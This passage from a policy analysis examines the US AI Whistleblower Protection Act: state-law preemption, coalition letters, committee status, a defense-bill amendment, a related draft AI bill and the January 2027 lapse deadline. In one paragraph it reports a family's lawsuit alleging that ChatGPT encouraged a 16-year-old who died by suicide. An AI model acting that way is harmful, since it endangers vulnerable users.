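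Workers in California could lose protection in such a trade. An employee there can now report a developer's false claims about following its own safety framework, because those claims violate SB 53. If Congress replaced SB 53 with the Act, the same report might have no protection unless it also revealed a federal violation, a security lapse or a substantial danger. Preemption would also leave little for the proposed amendment on state AI laws to cover. In arguing for that amendment, AIWI (2026) names California, New York, Colorado and Illinois as states that are moving faster than Congress.

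Even if the states could not regulate AI, a worker could still report a danger that breaks no law or a poorly secured model, so the signers go too far when they suggest that workers would have little to report under the Act. Their stronger point is about enforcement, because without AI laws a whistleblower might risk a career to inform officials who could do nothing.

The letter's most painful example supports the Act better than it supports the state laws. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His family's lawsuit accuses the chatbot of encouraging him, and OpenAI's systems reportedly detected warning signs. The signers say that no employee would have had legal protection for reporting such concerns outside the company. That is too sweeping, because section 740 might have protected an employee in New York. SB 53 would probably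 not have protected one in California even if it had been in force, because the harm falls far short of its threshold for catastrophic risk. The Act has no such threshold, so an employee who reasonably believed that the chatbot posed a substantial and specific danger to its users, and that the company was not responding appropriately, would have had a much better claim under it.

The argument for a single national standard is that companies would have one set of rules to follow. It could also help workers, whose protection currently depends on where they work. Even a lawyer may struggle to tell whether SB 53 covers a particular employee, while the Act would give everyone the same federal remedy. For a worker in a state that protects only reports of illegal conduct, exchanging state rules for the Act could be an improvement, at least in protection against retaliation.

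The December signers accept that Congress can enact uniform standards. They object to removing state laws without replacing them with strong federal ones, which they call "deregulation by another name." They also say that the companies demanding preemption have consistently opposed federal legislation, but they give no examples.

National standards and state laws can also coexist if Congress sets a minimum and lets states go further. Twenty organizations asked for this in a September 16, 2026, letter to Senate leaders that Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published. They wanted binding safety standards set by the government and mandatory independent audits of advanced models, and urged Congress not to replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones.

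The signers listed whistleblower protections and child-safety rules for chatbots as measures that "deserve Congress's attention" rather than as minimum demands, and they did not name the Act. Several of the AI and technology groups behind the June 2025 letter also signed this letter, including Encode AI, Public Knowledge and the Secure AI Project, but none of the whistleblower organizations did. The AI groups may still want the bill, but it is probably not their first priority in negotiating a wider AI law.

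### AI companies

No AI company or trade group appears on the three lists, and none is known to have taken a public position on the Act. The Information reports that several AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have lobbied against whistleblower protection legislation, arguing that it could reveal trade secrets. It does not report that they lobbied against this bill. It also reports that OpenAI has updated its policy for handling whistleblower complaints, after Anthropic took similar steps.

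OpenAI and Microsoft also lobbied before Trump signed the December 2025 order against state AI laws, according to Ronickher and Rothberg. That suggests an interest in limiting state regulation, but it is little evidence of either company's view of federal whistleblower protection.

The trade-secret objection is weaker against the Act than against a law that protected disclosures to the press, though a company could still worry that an agency or congressional office would leak what it received.

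## How far has the bill got in Congress?

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act is not law, and there is no sign that either chamber has voted on it. The House and Senate versions went to committee after their introduction on May 15, 2025, and appear to have stayed there. In June 2026, two of the Senate sponsors tried to attach nearly the same protections to the annual defense bill. There is no known report that they succeeded.

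### The two bills

According to U.S. Congress, Grassley introduced S. 1792 with five cosponsors: Republicans Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley, and Democrats Chris Coons, Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz. Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, joined later, bringing the bill's sponsors to four Democrats and three Republicans, including Grassley.

The bill is formally a ban on a kind of employment discrimination, so it went to the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions (HELP) rather than to a technology committee. The usual next steps are a hearing and then a markup, where members amend the bill and vote on whether to send it to the full Senate. In May 2026, a year after the bill was introduced, the legislative tracker BillTrack50 still listed the referral as the last action. No record of a hearing, markup or vote since then has turned up.

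Grassley has limited power to speed up the bill. He chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, but his own press release for that committee, *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, names the Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions (HELP) Committee as the one with jurisdiction. Bill Cassidy, who chairs HELP, decides which bills it takes up, which is why the 22 supporting groups addressed their June 2025 letter to him.

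Legisletter's *S. 1792*, another tracker's page, showed in June 2026 that Hawley was the only one of that committee's 23 members to have cosponsored the bill. Senators often vote for bills they haven't cosponsored, so the other 22 are not necessarily opponents, but few of them have shown that they want Cassidy to act. Cassidy and his committee do not appear to have explained the delay publicly.

The House bill, H.R. 3460, has a similar history. MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, named two Californians, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Ted Lieu, as the bill's leaders. The bill went to the House Committee on Education and Workforce. In February 2026, the American Institute of Physics' tracking page, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act of 2025*, listed one Republican and six Democratic cosponsors, and no action after the introduction.

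The bill has bipartisan support, but only 15 of the 535 members of Congress have declared their backing, counting Obernolte and the seven senators. Five of the 15 are Republicans.

### The defense bill

Congress has passed a National Defense Authorization Act every year for more than six decades, so members try to attach measures to it that might never get a vote on their own. Sayidali and colleagues think the defense bill gives the AI whistleblower protections their best chance of reaching a vote.

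Congress has passed whistleblower protections in defense bills before. The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2013 created the current protections for employees of federal contractors and grant recipients who report wrongdoing, as Gitau and colleagues note in arguing for wider coverage. The Anti-Money Laundering Act also passed as part of a defense bill, which became law on January 1, 2021, two days before that Congress ended.

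On June 24, 2026, Grassley and Coons submitted Senate amendment 6115 to S. 4784, the defense bill for fiscal year 2027, according to the Congressional Record (2026). The amendment was "ordered to lie on the table," which for a newly submitted amendment means only that the text is on file and a senator may call it up later, not that the Senate rejected it.

An amendment on file still has a long way to go:

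- The Senate has to adopt it, either in a separate vote or in a managers' package, a bundle of amendments that the senators in charge of the bill have agreed to accept together.
- It has to survive negotiations with the House, which writes its own defense bill.
- Both chambers have to pass the final text, and the president has to sign it or Congress has to override a veto.

Negotiators can also add a provision that neither chamber adopted, but its sponsors then depend entirely on the negotiators' goodwill.

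Amendment 6115 was one of many proposed to the defense bill. Senators submitted more than 230 on June 24 alone, and the Congressional Record (2026) for July 13 lists another 108. The Senate could have debated only a small share of them individually. The July list includes a second amendment from Grassley and Coons, number 6604, but doesn't give its subject. It could be a revised version of the whistleblower protections or something unrelated.

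Sayidali and colleagues describe the June amendment as "nearly identical" to the Act. They mention one difference, which is that the defense version strengthens the protections by covering contractors as well as employees. But S. 1792 already covers independent contractors, as all three of them had said a month earlier in their paper with Gitau. Their remark is therefore not enough to establish a real difference. It may be a slip, or the amendment may cover some further group, such as the employees of a contractor.

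They also find that both versions have the same gaps on silencing agreements, unpaid testers and company shares. By their account, a worker would get much the same protection whichever version passed.

Other AI measures got further. By mid-July, Senator Jim Banks of Indiana had got his AI OVERWATCH Act, which concerns exports of advanced AI chips, into the Senate's defense bill, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). In September, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the defense legislation earlier in the year. So the Senate was willing to use the defense bill for AI policy, but neither measure protects whistleblowers, and a place in the Senate's version does not guarantee one in the final law.

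The fate of amendment 6115 is unconfirmed. On August 20, Sayidali and colleagues described a vote as still to come. No evidence has turned up that the Senate adopted or rejected the amendment, or that its protections appear in the Senate, House or final text of the defense act. Searching the final text for terms specific to the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, such as "AI security vulnerability," would settle the question.

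### The Great American AI Act

In June 2026, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, also released a discussion draft of a much larger AI bill. Members circulate such drafts for comment before formally introducing a bill. The first title of the draft, U.S. Congress' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), deals with frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. It covers the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that evaluates such models, and then sets rules on transparency, independent verification and whistleblower protection.

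Sayidali and colleagues consider the AI Whistleblower Protection Act the strongest of the federal proposals. They say the Act and the defense amendment get most things right, and that the draft does so "to an extent." They write that all three proposals require only a reasonable belief, protect reports made inside the company as well as to outside authorities, and keep workers' claims out of forced arbitration.

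The draft may cover fewer workplaces than the Act, because its whistleblower provisions are in a title on frontier AI, while the Act would also cover a bank or hospital that uses AI. Neither the draft nor the Act would protect unpaid testers.

The Act would protect workers who report a danger that breaks no law. Sayidali and colleagues call this its defining feature but don't say whether the draft shares it, which is the most important comparison between the two. If the draft protected only reports of violations, it would not cover the employee in Bullock and Arnold's cyberattack example, the kind of worker the Act was largely designed to protect.

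They say that all three proposals would stop a company from enforcing a nondisclosure agreement against a whistleblower, and that all three leave it uncertain whether a whistleblower could recover lost equity. They do not say whether the draft provides double back pay, as the Act does.

The draft does have the advantage of giving companies federal duties that they could violate. The Act protects reports of AI-related violations of federal law, but few federal laws yet govern how AI developers behave. In early June, for example, President Trump signed an order asking developers to submit frontier models to the government for up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners," according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Submission is voluntary, so a company that refused would violate no law, and an employee who reported the refusal would need to point to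 a substantial and specific danger or a security lapse to be protected.

The Act and a federal law requiring transparency would work better together than either would alone. An employee who reported a breach of the transparency law would be reporting a federal violation, so the Act would protect the report without proof of danger.

But the draft would also override state laws on the development of AI models for three years, Tech Policy Press reports, affecting California, New York and Illinois. States would keep their power over how people deploy and use AI, and their general laws would still apply.

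SB 53 and the RAISE Act look the most exposed to suspension by Congress, since both regulate the companies that develop models. California's section 1102.5 would presumably remain in force because it is a general law, but it would protect fewer reports, because a developer could not violate state duties that Congress had suspended. Workers in New York would probably lose less protection, since section 740 does not depend on a violation.

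This comes close to the bargain that the whistleblower coalition rejected in December 2025. Unlike a bare override, the draft would lapse after three years and would replace the state duties with some federal ones. Whether that would satisfy the coalition depends on how strong the federal duties are. The coalition wrote its December letter six months before the draft.

The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* called the draft the best chance yet for significant federal action on AI, but reported opposition from industry, civil society and labor groups. It was still a draft when Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August, and there has been no sign of a vote since. Obernolte's double role gives whistleblower protection a second route through the House, but that route ties it to a far more contentious argument over state law.

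### The deadline

This Congress ends on January 3, 2027. S. 1792 and H.R. 3460 will lapse if they have not become law by then, and Amendment 6115 would lapse with the defense bill it was meant to change. Supporters could reintroduce the Act with the same text within days, but the new bills would have new numbers and go back to committee, and supporters would have to collect cosponsors again.

The ordinary committee process is too slow for the few weeks left in December 2026, but Congress has shortcuts. The Senate can take a bill from a committee and pass it by unanimous consent, though any senator can block this by objecting. The House can suspend its usual rules and pass a bill with a two-thirds majority. Party leaders could also add the protections to a larger bill that Congress has to pass before it leaves, which is how the Anti-Money Laundering Act became law late in an earlier Congress.

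A lapse would delay protection, but it would also let the sponsors revise the bill without amending it in committee. Grassley has already seen workers lose cases because a definition was unclear. He and Senator Patrick Leahy, a Vermont Democrat, wrote the whistleblower provision of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. According to Gitau and colleagues, the two senators later complained that the Labor Department had read the provision too narrowly and that more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases were dismissed as a result. Many of those workers lost because they worked for a private subsidiary of a public company. Congress did not extend the law to subsidiaries until 2010.

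The Act's present wording could leave a similar gap for outside testers of AI models. Supporters could try to close it in a reintroduced bill, but a worker whom a company punishes in the meantime may have no federal claim. A later law would not necessarily apply to retaliation that happened before it passed.
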